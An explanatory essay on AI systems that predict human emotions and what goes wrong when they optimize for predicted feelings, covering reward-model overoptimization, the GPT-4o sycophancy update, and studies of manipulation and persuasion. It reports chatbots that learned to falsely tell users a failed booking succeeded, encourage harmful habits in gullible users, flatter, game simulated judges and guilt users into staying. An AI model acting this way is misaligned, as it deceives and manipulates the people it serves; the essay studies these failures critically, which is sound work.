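*Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues, 2025) compared models' ratings of words and photographs with people's average ratings. The researchers ran each model twenty times, as if it were twenty participants, and averaged its answers. For one set of photographs, the ratings of OpenAI's GPT-4o correlated with people's at 0.89 for valence and 0.81 for arousal. For words, the correlation was about 0.9 for happiness, sadness, anger, fear and disgust.

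Each model's twenty answers varied less than people's did for the same word or picture. This is partly because of the study's design, since running one model twenty times is more like asking one person twenty times than asking twenty people. But anyone who used the model in place of a survey would estimate the average well and overestimate how much people agree.

### Guessing what a stranger felt

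CAREBench, the test by Sun and colleagues, is more demanding because the correct answers come from the person who lived through the event. The team asked 1,000 people in Britain and the United States to describe a recent emotional event in their lives. A chatbot combined each person's answers into a story of about 95 words, which that person checked. The participants then explained what the event had meant to them, rated it on 22 of the judgements from appraisal theory, such as who was responsible, and picked from a list the emotions they had felt.

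For 500 of the stories, five strangers and six language models each tried to work out the same things from the story alone. The team scored the emotion guesses with *F1*, which combines the share of guessed emotions that were right with the share of real emotions that were guessed. A perfect score is 1. Suppose the widow felt sad, guilty and lonely, and a model guesses sad, guilty, angry and anxious. Two of its four guesses are right, and it has found two of her three emotions, so its F1 is 2 × 2/(4 + 3) = 0.57.

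The table gives results for the human readers and three of the models. The per-story figures are averages of each story's F1, while the pooled figures are calculated from all the emotions in all the stories together.

| | Negative, per story | Negative, pooled | Positive, per story | Positive, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human readers | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
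| GPT-5.2 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 3.5 (9 billion parameters) | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The models were clearly better than the readers at identifying negative emotions. They were also better at judging how strong the emotions were. Claude's typical error was 27% smaller than the readers' for negative emotions and 18% smaller for positive ones.

The models did worse than the readers on positive emotions when the team scored each story separately, but about as well when it pooled the emotions from all the stories. Pooling gives more weight to stories with many positive emotions, so the models' extra mistakes were probably in stories with few or none. The models tended to miss hope, gratitude and inspiration. In a story about a funeral, for example, a model might find the widow's grief and guilt but miss her gratitude to the people who came.

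Strangers are also easy to outperform at this task. The team paid readers £1.68 or less per story, and none of the readers knew the writer. A sister who knew about the promise to the husband would probably guess the widow's feelings much better. The test also gives the models an advantage they wouldn't have at a funeral, because the writers had already chosen the details that mattered and put them into words.

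Sun and colleagues then tested whether including the person's reasons would improve the predictions. When they added the person's own explanation to the story, all six models became better at predicting the 22 judgements, though not at naming emotions on the per-story measure. When the models had to write and use their own explanations, the results mostly got worse. GPT-5.2's per-story score for negative emotions fell by 0.10, to about 0.53, which is below the human readers' score. The models tended to exaggerate the emotions in their explanations, and this seems to have made their predictions worse. To predict how the widow feels about the football song, a machine would do better to ask her why it matters than to make up a reason.

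### People who differ from the average

These methods work best at predicting the responses most people share. Averaged facial expressions predict how people feel on average, and language models can predict what usually frightens people. Value learning also needs to cover people whose responses are unusual, and the evidence for them is worse.

Sun and colleagues tested whether models could predict which of 22 judgements a story's five readers would disagree about most. The readers might all agree that an event was important, for example, but disagree about who was to blame for it. Picking at random would find the most disputed judgement 4.5% of the time, and four smaller open models found it between 3.4% and 5.4% of the time. Descriptions of the readers' backgrounds and personalities helped little, and when the models were also given the readers' reasons, the best score was 8.6%. With only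 five readers, the most disputed judgement depends partly on chance, so even an excellent model would often miss it. The team didn't run this test on Claude or GPT-5.2, which might have done better.

However, stronger models don't necessarily do better. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. With help from GPT-4o, the researchers put together 270 everyday situations covering 15 emotions, such as guilt and pride. The models and 72 Americans rated the situations as if they were in them, using 17 scales, such as how pleasant each situation was and how much effort it took. People's ratings could differ quite a lot between two situations that both involved guilt, but the models' ratings differed much less.

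The researchers had a simple program guess the emotion from the ratings alone. It scored an F1 of 0.26 with people's ratings and between 0.63 and 0.80 with the models'. The models seem to apply one standard pattern of guilt to most situations that involve it, and the more advanced models had the most uniform patterns. Telling a model to answer as someone of a particular nationality made almost no difference. Giving it a personality made its answers more varied, but the personalities that added the most variety also moved the answers further from people's. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

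The differences between people were partly consistent. The researchers split the situations that each person had rated into two random halves, and how someone differed from others in one half predicted how they differed in the other (r = 0.66). This matters for fairness because a program's errors can fall on the same people every time without changing its accuracy score. Suppose a program predicts the majority's response to ten songs for 100 mourners, and ten mourners feel differently about each song. The program is right 90% of the time. If different mourners disagree each time, everyone gets about one wrong prediction. But if the same ten disagree every time, the program is wrong about them on every song and right about everyone else.

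Some groups are likely to be among those ten. *Late Fusion Model for Emotion Recognition from Facial Expressions and Biosignals* describes earlier tests where programs that read faces had limited accuracy with autistic children, whose expressions may not match their feelings in the way the programs were built to recognize. A system that learned values from such readings would learn the wrong things about these children, and more data from other people would not correct the errors.

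A machine could avoid some of this harm by asking at the right times, as Russell's hotel-booking robot does. If funeral software could identify which songs divide people, it could ask the widow about those and choose the others itself.

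## What happens when a machine pursues predicted feelings

If a predictor badly overrates one march among a thousand songs, hardly anyone will notice as long as it is only used to describe them. But a funeral home that picks the song with the highest score will probably pick that march. This is an example of Goodhart's law, and the damage depends on what kind of errors the predictor makes.

### The best song of a thousand

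Suppose the funeral home wants the most pleasant of 1,000 songs, and their true pleasantness follows a normal distribution. A perfect predictor would pick the best song, which on average is 3.24 standard deviations more pleasant than the average song.

Suppose the predictor's correlation with true pleasantness is 0.67, the average for the best valence models in Eerola and Anderson's meta-analysis. Suppose also that its errors are normally distributed, like pleasantness itself, and unrelated to how pleasant a song is. For each standard deviation that a song's predicted pleasantness is above the mean, its true pleasantness is then on average 0.67 standard deviations above the mean. The predictor's top pick therefore averages 0.67 × 3.24, or about 2.2, standard deviations above the mean in true pleasantness.

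The rest of the high score is luck. If a predictor's score is the true score plus noise, the real share of any unusually high score is the variance of the true scores divided by the combined variance of the true scores and the noise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses this formula to explain the mildest form of Goodhart's law. Here the real share is 0.67², or 45%. The winning song scores 4.84 on average, of which 2.17 is real and 2.67 is error. Shrinking every score by 55% would make the forecasts right on average, but the same song would still win.

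With errors like these, searching through more songs still improves the pick. The best of a million songs averages 4.86, so the imperfect predictor's pick from a million averages 0.67 × 4.86 = 3.26, as good as a perfect predictor's pick from a thousand. The result is worse for one particular listener. In the earlier example, a program that captured everything listeners share had a correlation of only 0.41 with one person's ratings, so its pick from a thousand songs would average 1.3 for her.

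### A few very large errors

The gain can almost disappear if the predictor occasionally makes a huge mistake. For example, its errors might be the same as before for 99 songs in 100 but about nine times larger for the other one, perhaps because of a strange instrument or a damaged recording.

| Predictor | Correlation with true score | Average true score of its top pick from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
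| Perfect | 1 | 3.2 |
| Ordinary errors | 0.67 | 2.2 |
| Ordinary errors, with huge ones for 1 song in 100 | 0.56 | 0.2 |

About ten of the 1,000 songs have a huge error, and one of those ten ranks first about 96% of the time. Yet a correlation of 0.56 is close to the average for all the valence models in the meta-analysis. If all the errors were normal, a predictor with that correlation would pick songs averaging 1.8. An engineer therefore can't use the usual measure of accuracy to judge whether a predictor is safe to search with.

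Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved what happens as the selection gets stricter and stricter. They consider "heavy-tailed" errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the errors get larger. If such errors are independent of the true scores, and the true scores have much lighter tails, the selected songs end up no better on average than songs picked at random. If the errors have light tails instead, the true scores of the selected songs keep rising. (The errors in the table aren't strictly heavy-tailed, but over a thousand songs they do much the same damage.)

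This also weakens a common safeguard. Developers often train a chatbot to earn high scores from a *reward model*, a network that learned from people's choices between answers. To stop the chatbot from exploiting the network's mistakes, they penalise it for drifting from its original behaviour, as measured by KL divergence. The KL divergence is about 5.9 for a system that always gives the best of 1,000 answers.

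Suppose a flaw in the reward model causes one answer in a million to score a million points. A chatbot that gave such an answer once in a thousand times would raise its average score by about 1,000 points with a drift of only 0.006, so the penalty for drift would hardly discourage it.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found little sign of them, though they could not search every possible output. They suspect that reward models instead fail in practice because their errors depend on the true score. In one of their examples, a predictor is exact for very good and very bad items and makes mistakes only on middling ones. A search for extremely high predicted scores then finds only middling items, even though the errors have light tails.

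Music predictors could fail similarly on unfamiliar songs, since most of the models Dai and colleagues tested predicted valence much less accurately on a new collection. A search through a million songs will reach many unlike the training songs, and the scores are least reliable for those.

### What the score leaves out

So far the goal has been pleasantness, and the only problem has been measuring it. But the widow also cares about her promise to her husband, which even a perfectly accurate pleasantness score leaves out.

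*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when a machine pursues only some of the things people value. In its example, a website recommends posts, and its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of the content and the community's wellbeing. The total value is the sum of these four amounts, but people's attention is limited, so the squares of the amounts can add up to no more than 100. The designer tells the system to increase only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure.

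The table follows this system from an invented starting point, assuming that nothing can fall below zero.

| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Wellbeing | Score pursued | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system makes things better, because it takes a little from what is plentiful and adds to what is scarce. After the midpoint its score keeps rising while the total value falls. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that under fairly general conditions, such as diminishing returns from each good, a system like this eventually leaves people worse off than when it started. There is no limit to how much worse off they can become if the neglected goods can fall far enough.

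This is hard to notice because the results improve at first. A funeral home that started using a pleasantness score might get grateful letters for months, because it would first drop the songs that nobody liked or wanted. It would only later start replacing songs that mourners had painful reasons for choosing.

A score can also go wrong by rewarding a step towards the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which a machine can work towards a large reward that takes a very long time to reach. If the score gives even a small reward for an intermediate step, the machine scores highest by staying at that step forever. Feeling understood may be a step of this kind. It can help a man face a quarrel with his sister, but a chatbot that earned points whenever he felt understood might score higher if he kept talking about the quarrel and never phoned her.

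### Scores that rise and then fall

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured how far a system can pursue a learned score before the results get worse. Having people judge every answer would have cost too much, so the team used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. Smaller models learned to imitate its judgements from 90,000 comparisons between answers. The team then sought high scores from these smaller models, either by picking the highest-scoring of up to 60,000 answers or by training a chatbot.

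As optimization for a small model's score increased, the stand-in's score for the chosen answers rose and then fell. When the small model picked the best of many answers, the gain in the stand-in's score followed d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the drift, and α and β depend on the small model. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 for the best of about 1,400 answers and drops to 1.16 for the best of 60,000.

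If the small models' errors had been independent and normally distributed, a harder search would always have helped, so the fall must have come from worse kinds of error. Larger models and more comparisons helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons a small model did little better than chance.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a stand-in of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The largest gain a system could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that square root, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase it by only about 40%. A plain logarithm fitted some of the results almost as well, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula.

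Aouad and colleagues conclude that training on a reward model is much like picking the best of many normally distributed options from noisy ratings, as the funeral home does with its thousand songs. Neither team tested its results on people, and testing with a stand-in can't reveal mistakes that the stand-in shares with the small models.

### A chatbot rewarded for a simulated user's feelings

The emotional version of this training already exists. *RLVER*, the project mentioned earlier from the Chinese company Tencent, rewards a chatbot for a simulated user's final emotion score (out of 100). The language model DeepSeek-V3 plays the user and works out how each reply would make the user feel. The chatbot's instructions are to improve a friend's mood or become closer to them.

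Training raised a small chatbot's average score from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the best commercial models of mid-2025. The share of conversations that ended with the user in a very bad mood fell from 76% to 9%. In everyday chat, which it had not trained on, its score rose from 37.8 to 62.1. It scored 59.6 with simulated users who were more reserved about their feelings and needs, so what it learned worked on more than one kind.

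However, all of these users were simulated. The main evidence that they resemble people comes from *Sentient Agent as a Judge*, by the simulator's designers (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025). The paper reports a correlation of 0.82 between the emotion scores and scores on a questionnaire that psychologists use to assess relationships between counsellors and clients. But DeepSeek-V3 filled in the questionnaire, using the thoughts it had written for the simulated user. The correlation is evidence that DeepSeek-V3 is consistent with itself, and it would be just as high if the simulated users were nothing like real ones.

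In half of the 500 training conversations, the simulated users wanted advice, criticism, help with self-reflection, or an analysis of other people's behaviour. In about a quarter, they wanted praise or agreement that they were not at fault. But the simulator could respond well to general encouragement even when the user was supposed to want something else, and the chatbot came to praise users much more often. The team checked that the chatbot was not earning its reward by writing longer replies, which rules out only one way of exploiting the simulator.

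*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) tested whether this sort of training changes a chatbot's judgement. It trained the same small model that RLVER used, again with simulated users, and then asked the model who was at fault in disputes between people. After training, the model took the user's side more readily. The effect depended on the simulator giving larger rewards for replies that validation-seekers prefer, and its strength varied between training runs. Nobody has yet tested whether training with real users would have the same effect.

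Models also learn to score well with a simulated judge in ways that would annoy a person. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) trained models to continue conversations as people would, using a small language model as the judge. The models learned to write very long replies, affirm everything repeatedly and be excessively polite. The researchers filtered out some of these tricks and added a reward based on length, but the models learned new ones.

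### Music models and emotion

Hasumi and Naptali (2026) trained a model to rate music, not to play on people's feelings as their title, *Aligning MusicLLM with Emotion using Instruction Tuning and Feedback-Driven Alignment*, suggests. Given a song, the model writes a sentence rating the song's valence or arousal on a scale from 1 to 9. Its reward is minus the squared difference between its rating and the one in the dataset. If the dataset's rating is 3, an answer of 5 gets −4 and an answer of 3.5 gets −0.25.

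The method made the model's ratings more accurate, raising R² on one collection from 0.38 to 0.56 for arousal and from 0.26 to 0.55 for valence. Chatbot developers use the same kind of training to make answers more pleasing, but here the model gets the most reward for a sad song by correctly rating it as sad. It makes no music, and its reward doesn't rise when listeners feel better, so the training doesn't push it to cheer people up. Hasumi and Naptali tested the model only against existing ratings, some of which come from a music website's tags and a dictionary of emotional words.

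Programs that make music don't yet convey emotions very precisely. In *Almoclips*, Go, Han and colleagues (2025) asked six of them for short clips expressing emotions such as "happy", "scared" or "gloomy", then had 111 Korean speakers rate the emotion each clip conveyed. The four open-source programs conveyed less pleasant emotions than requested, while the two commercial ones, Suno and Udio, conveyed more pleasant emotions. Clips from all six sounded more neutral than intended.

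Go and colleagues suggest that listeners may hear more pleasant emotions in music they like or that has better sound quality. If so, a company that improved its program by picking the clips people preferred could unintentionally make its sad music less sad. A program that composed music to raise a predicted feeling would combine the composer's errors with the predictor's, and it could search through songs nobody has heard.

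### The GPT-4o update

The best-known failure with real users began on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that its answers were aimed too much at pleasing users. Besides flattering people, it endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later, and described the failure in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

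OpenAI had made several changes at once, each of which had looked helpful on its own. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The company believes that together the changes weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It noted that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that it had relied too much on short-term reactions.

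The update scored well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. It later said that releasing the update was the wrong decision.

A thumbs-up isn't quite a predicted feeling, and OpenAI did not say how much of the problem came from that reward alone. The episode is still the most relevant evidence here because it involved real people's reactions. Many of them probably did enjoy being agreed with. Predicting their enjoyment more accurately would not have fixed the model, because the score didn't measure whether the answers were true or good for them.

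Sycophancy has continued since that update. *FIGS* (2026) tested three recent assistants in conversations designed to elicit it. The rate of sycophancy was 38–42% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 57–64% for GLM 5.3 and 67–72% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, depending on which model played the user.

### How to pursue a score more safely

Engineers can estimate how uncertain each score is and avoid songs whose high scores are doubtful. One way is to train several predictors and trust a high score only when they agree. In the example with the huge errors, this would bring the average pick back up from 0.2 to about 2.2 if the predictors disagreed about the badly misjudged songs. But predictors trained on the same ratings may all make the same mistake. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier research in which groups of reward models reduced this kind of exploitation but didn't eliminate it.

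Engineers can also limit how hard the system pursues its score. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty for drifting had about the same effect as stopping the training early, which helps if engineers know when to stop. In Aouad and colleagues' theory, the permitted drift should grow with the logarithm of the number of human comparisons. Because drift grows with the logarithm of the number of answers searched, ten times as much data justifies searching about ten times as many answers. Kwa and colleagues showed that such limits can fail when errors are heavy-tailed, and suggested a reward with an upper bound instead, which RLVER already uses. A bound prevents extreme scores, but it doesn't separate the songs that deserve 9 out of 9 from those that score 9 without deserving it.

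Using several measures helps capture what a single score leaves out. If the designer of the recommendation system also told it to increase diversity, total value would start at 16 and reach 20 before ending at 17.3, though wellbeing would still fall to zero. *Echo-N1* (2025) found that reward models trained to judge empathy needed a second term in their own training reward, covering the reasoning behind each judgement, to keep them from exploiting that reward. However, GPT-4o got worse after OpenAI added a measure, because the new one diluted an older one that mattered more.

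The most effective remedy in the song example is to ask people again. Suppose the funeral home uses its predictor only to draw up a shortlist of 20 songs, has people rate those accurately, and plays the winner. With ordinary errors, the winner's true score averages about 3.0, up from 2.2 and close to the perfect predictor's 3.24. With the huge errors, it averages about 2.9, up from 0.2, because only about four of the 20 songs are on the list by mistake and people can tell which ones when they hear them.

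Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell reached a similar conclusion, proving that a machine whose score omits some human values can keep improving things if people regularly update the score to cover whatever they currently care about most. The machine must also move slowly enough for people to keep up, waste nothing, and not interfere with the updates.

Fresh ratings help only if people answer the right question. *MIMESIS* (2026), which trains systems on simulated users, warns that higher rewards don't guarantee that users benefit, and neither does approval from real users. OpenAI had fresh ratings from people who tried the new GPT-4o, and they liked it. If a funeral home asked mourners only whether the music was pleasant, it would learn that they preferred the hymn. To learn about the widow's promise, it would have to ask her a different question.

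## Whether predicting feelings invites manipulation

Suppose the undertaker's software predicts that the widow will feel relieved if he tells her that her husband changed his mind about the football song. He tells her so, although it isn't true, and she is relieved. The prediction was right and her relief is real, but she would object if she knew how he had produced it.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that scrutiny by deceiving them. Pressure can bypass it too, for example when a lonely host makes a guest feel guilty for leaving.

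A dishonest undertaker might ask the software what lie to tell a widow. The software might also suggest the lie without being asked, if its designers trained it with rewards for making people feel relieved and such lies earned those rewards.

### Why a system might change the person

In the assistance games described earlier, θ stood for what a person wants, and it usually stayed the same. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) let θ change and use it for a person's whole state of mind, including emotions and beliefs as well as preferences.

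Let R(a; θ) be the rating that someone in state θ gives to an action a. Suppose a system maximises R(a₁; θ₁) + R(a₂; θ₂) + …, the sum of the ratings people give at the time of each action. It can increase this sum either by choosing actions that people like better or by choosing actions that change θ so that people give higher ratings later, and both kinds of increase count equally.

In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes the theories at first and rates them −100. But seeing them makes him a believer, and from then on he rates them +100 each time. Doing nothing earns 0. The table shows the running totals, with each step counted as one day.

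| Days | Do nothing | Show theories, rated by Bob each day | Show theories, rated by Bob as he was at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −100 | −100 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −200 |
| 3 | 0 | 100 | −300 |
| 10 | 0 | 800 | −1,000 |

If the system plans for three days or more, it gets the most reward by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Better predictions of his feelings wouldn't prevent this, because the plan looks worthwhile only if the system correctly predicts his later satisfaction.

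The gain doesn't need to be large. If a system loses C on the first day by changing someone and gains g on every later day, it has a net gain once it plans for more than 1 + C/g days. With a loss of 100 and a gain of 1 a day, planning less than four months ahead is enough. Carroll and colleagues proved a more general version of this for permanent changes.

A system that planned for only one day would leave Bob alone, but short-term planning causes other problems. A website that optimizes only for the next click has an incentive to show clickbait, which gets the click but makes users trust the site less afterwards.

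Hibbard's remedy was to have people as they are now judge the future, which corresponds to the last column of the table. This protects Bob if he starts out as a sceptic, but if he already believes the theories, a system that uses his present ratings will keep showing them to him and push him back towards them if he begins to have doubts. Similarly, a widow might feel in the first week that cheering up would be disloyal, and a system that used her ratings from that week would help her stay miserable.

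Serving a person's original wishes can also change that person in ways they come to regret. Carroll and colleagues describe Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

They compare eight possible objectives and find that each one either rewards some influence that people wouldn't want or is too cautious to be very useful. The most cautious lets a system act only in ways that every version of the person would prefer to inaction, which in Bob's case rules out every action.

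Forbidding all influence would be a mistake, since teachers and therapists change people for a living. Carroll and colleagues point out that we can't tell from the numbers alone which changes are acceptable. Suppose the system gets Bob to go running, which he hates on the first day and loves afterwards. The table would be the same, but most people would think the system had done him a favour.

The risk of manipulation depends on how personal the predictions are. The V2V model gives each video the same score whoever is watching, so a system that maximised this score would gain nothing by changing the viewer's tastes. A predictor that tracked how the widow's feelings changed would be more accurate about her, but a system that maximised that predictor's score could gain by changing her.

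### Manipulation that nobody asked for

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a chatbot rewarded only for pleasing people would learn to manipulate them. The researchers started with a small Llama 3 model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and gave each reply the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers then trained the chatbot to give more of the replies that users liked, and repeated the process.

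Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket for the user, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the failure and couldn't see what the tool had done, so the chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded. In another, users talked to the chatbot as they might to a therapist and wanted approval for a harmful habit, and it learned to encourage them.

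In these two settings, the chatbot mostly exploited wishes that users already had. A third was closer to Bob's case. Users were unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking, and if they tried it they enjoyed it and rated later replies more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead. (Williams and colleagues admit that this setting was unrealistic.)

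Most people who talk to a therapist probably don't want encouragement in their worst habits. So the team repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of the users written as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from their background and encouraged bad habits only in them. A chatbot that gives 100 users sound advice might please 98 of them, but one that tells the other two what they want to hear pleases all 100. The result held even when the team did not explicitly describe the users as gullible.

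The manipulation is hard to detect because nearly everyone who tests the chatbot will get good advice. Standard tests for flattery and abusive language mostly missed it. When the team had the chatbot write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

The obvious remedies helped only a little. Adding ordinary safety training data had little effect on the therapy chatbot, even when that data made up three quarters of the total. The team also had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from lying about whether the booking had succeeded, but it began to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

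All the users were simulated, and the researchers had instructed some of them to reward bad behaviour. The experiment therefore shows what a chatbot will learn if a few people give such feedback, but not how many people do. Williams and colleagues cite a parallel study in which training on ratings from real people taught models to convince them that wrong answers were right. OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which was trained partly on thumbs-up ratings from real users, caused the model to flatter people, though there is no evidence that it targeted vulnerable users.

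### When users say goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends, partners or confidants. Many earn money from advertising or subscriptions, so their makers have a reason to keep people talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how these chatbots respond when a user wants to leave.

Researchers had GPT-4o play the user in 1,200 short conversations on six popular chatbot apps. After four exchanges, GPT-4o said goodbye, and two of the researchers judged whether the chatbot's reply was emotionally manipulative. On five of the apps, 37% of replies were manipulative, ranging from 59% on PolyBuzz to 13.5% on Chai. In some, the chatbot complained that the user was leaving too soon, and in others it implied that leaving would hurt it. The sixth app, Flourish, whose purpose is users' wellbeing, gave no manipulative replies.

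We can't tell from the audit whether the companies designed these replies. The models might have learned them from training that rewarded long conversations, or from the way characters talk in stories. Flourish shows that a company can avoid such replies.

The team tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie gave one of six fixed replies, and people could then leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

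| Jessie's reply | Average extra time (seconds) | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 16 | 0.2 |
| There is one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 |
| Grabs the user's arm (in words) | 63 | 1.6 |
| Complains of getting no answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| Asks if the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 |
| Claims to need the user | 42 | 0.9 |

The researchers also asked people how they had felt straight after Jessie's reply. Enjoyment did not explain why anyone stayed. Curiosity explained why people stayed after the hint that there was more to say, and anger explained some of the extra messages, because some people stayed to tell Jessie off. Guilt made no measurable difference, though people may not feel guilty about leaving a chatbot they have only just met.

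The team read 250 of the conversations in which people had written back. In three quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving. Many stayed polite even when Jessie was not. In a separate experiment, the same tactics made people feel more manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app, so a company that uses these tactics may eventually lose customers.

### Open and hidden persuasion

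Changing what someone believes or how much they give to charity is harder than keeping their attention for another minute. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations. The people being persuaded rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. AI moved their ratings 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had picked the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

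In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizeable effects on people's actions and opinions.

These effects fade. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants again, typically after ten months, and found that the AI models' effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, they found no effect on a new donation decision. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the effect on opinions remained after one month.

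People in these studies knew, or could easily tell, that someone was trying to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion that people might not notice in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. Some people had a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

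Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. The hidden effect may have been small because people rarely bring up economic policy, which would give the chatbot few opportunities to persuade them, rather than because they resist hidden arguments. The result is still reassuring, because a real chatbot would have equally few opportunities. Velez and colleagues add that a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation, so survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy.

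Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, similarly argues that studies find AI more persuasive than experts, but that there is no evidence it is this persuasive outside those studies. Companion apps are a partial exception. De Freitas and colleagues found attempts to influence people in real products, but measured the effects only in an experiment.

### How much depends on predicting feelings

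Most of the persuasion in these studies doesn't seem to depend on predicting feelings. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI models replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. The limit also cut factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in how persuasive each group was.

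Emotional skill may still have contributed. The limit lowered people's ratings of the arguments by about 12 points, but it also lowered their sense of being understood by about 7. Shorter replies have less room for both sympathy and facts. But human persuaders who relied on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

For the donations, the researchers had told Claude to explain what each gift would achieve. People said Claude stirred their emotions more than the fundraisers did. But they also rated it higher on everything else the researchers asked about, so these ratings may mostly reflect how convinced they were.

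Argyle and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that political messages tailored to each person work much better than a standard one. This suggests that understanding the individual may not be the key to persuasion, but the evidence is indirect, because tailoring a message to someone's background or politics is different from responding to their mood.

The goodbye experiment didn't require any prediction about the individual either, since Jessie gave everyone in a group the same reply. Writing such a reply takes only a general idea of what makes people stay. The funeral home could similarly put up a sign saying that most families choose the better coffin.

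Predicting people's reactions mattered most in Williams and colleagues' experiment, where the chatbot had to identify which users would reward harmful encouragement. This suggests that such predictions may be more useful for choosing whom to manipulate than for deciding what to say. For example, a con man can send the same letter to all his victims if he knows who will answer it.

None of these studies isolates the effect of predicting feelings. Researchers could do so by giving two copies of a chatbot the same task, such as raising donations. One copy would receive accurate predictions of how each person would feel about its possible replies, and the other would receive predictions made about someone else. If both raised the same amount, the accurate predictions would not have helped the chatbot raise money.

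### Using the same predictions to protect people

A system that can recognise a vulnerable user can also protect her. De Freitas and colleagues mention an earlier study in which a small share of companion-app users told the chatbot about a mental health crisis and often got an inadequate or harmful reply. A model that recognised distress well could refer such users to a helpline or a human counsellor.

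A model that predicts which users are in crisis would often be wrong about the people it flags, because crises are rare. Suppose 100 of an app's 10,000 users are in crisis, and the model identifies 90 of them but also flags 5% of everyone else. It would then flag 585 people, of whom 495 were not in crisis. That many false alarms is acceptable if the chatbot responds by gently asking people how they are, but not if it calls the police.

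Mazeika and colleagues hope that predicted wellbeing could replace watch time as the goal of recommender systems. The goodbye experiment partly supports this idea. All five tactics kept people chatting longer, but not because they enjoyed it, and some made people angry. Rewarding an app for how users feel would therefore encourage these tactics much less than rewarding it for conversation time, at least if its predictions covered anger as well as pleasure.

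But Williams and colleagues' chatbot also had a reward based on users' reactions, and it learned to lie. A user who is falsely told that his ticket is booked is happy until he gets to the airport. Measuring his feelings a week later would catch that lie, but it wouldn't help with Bob, who would still be satisfied.

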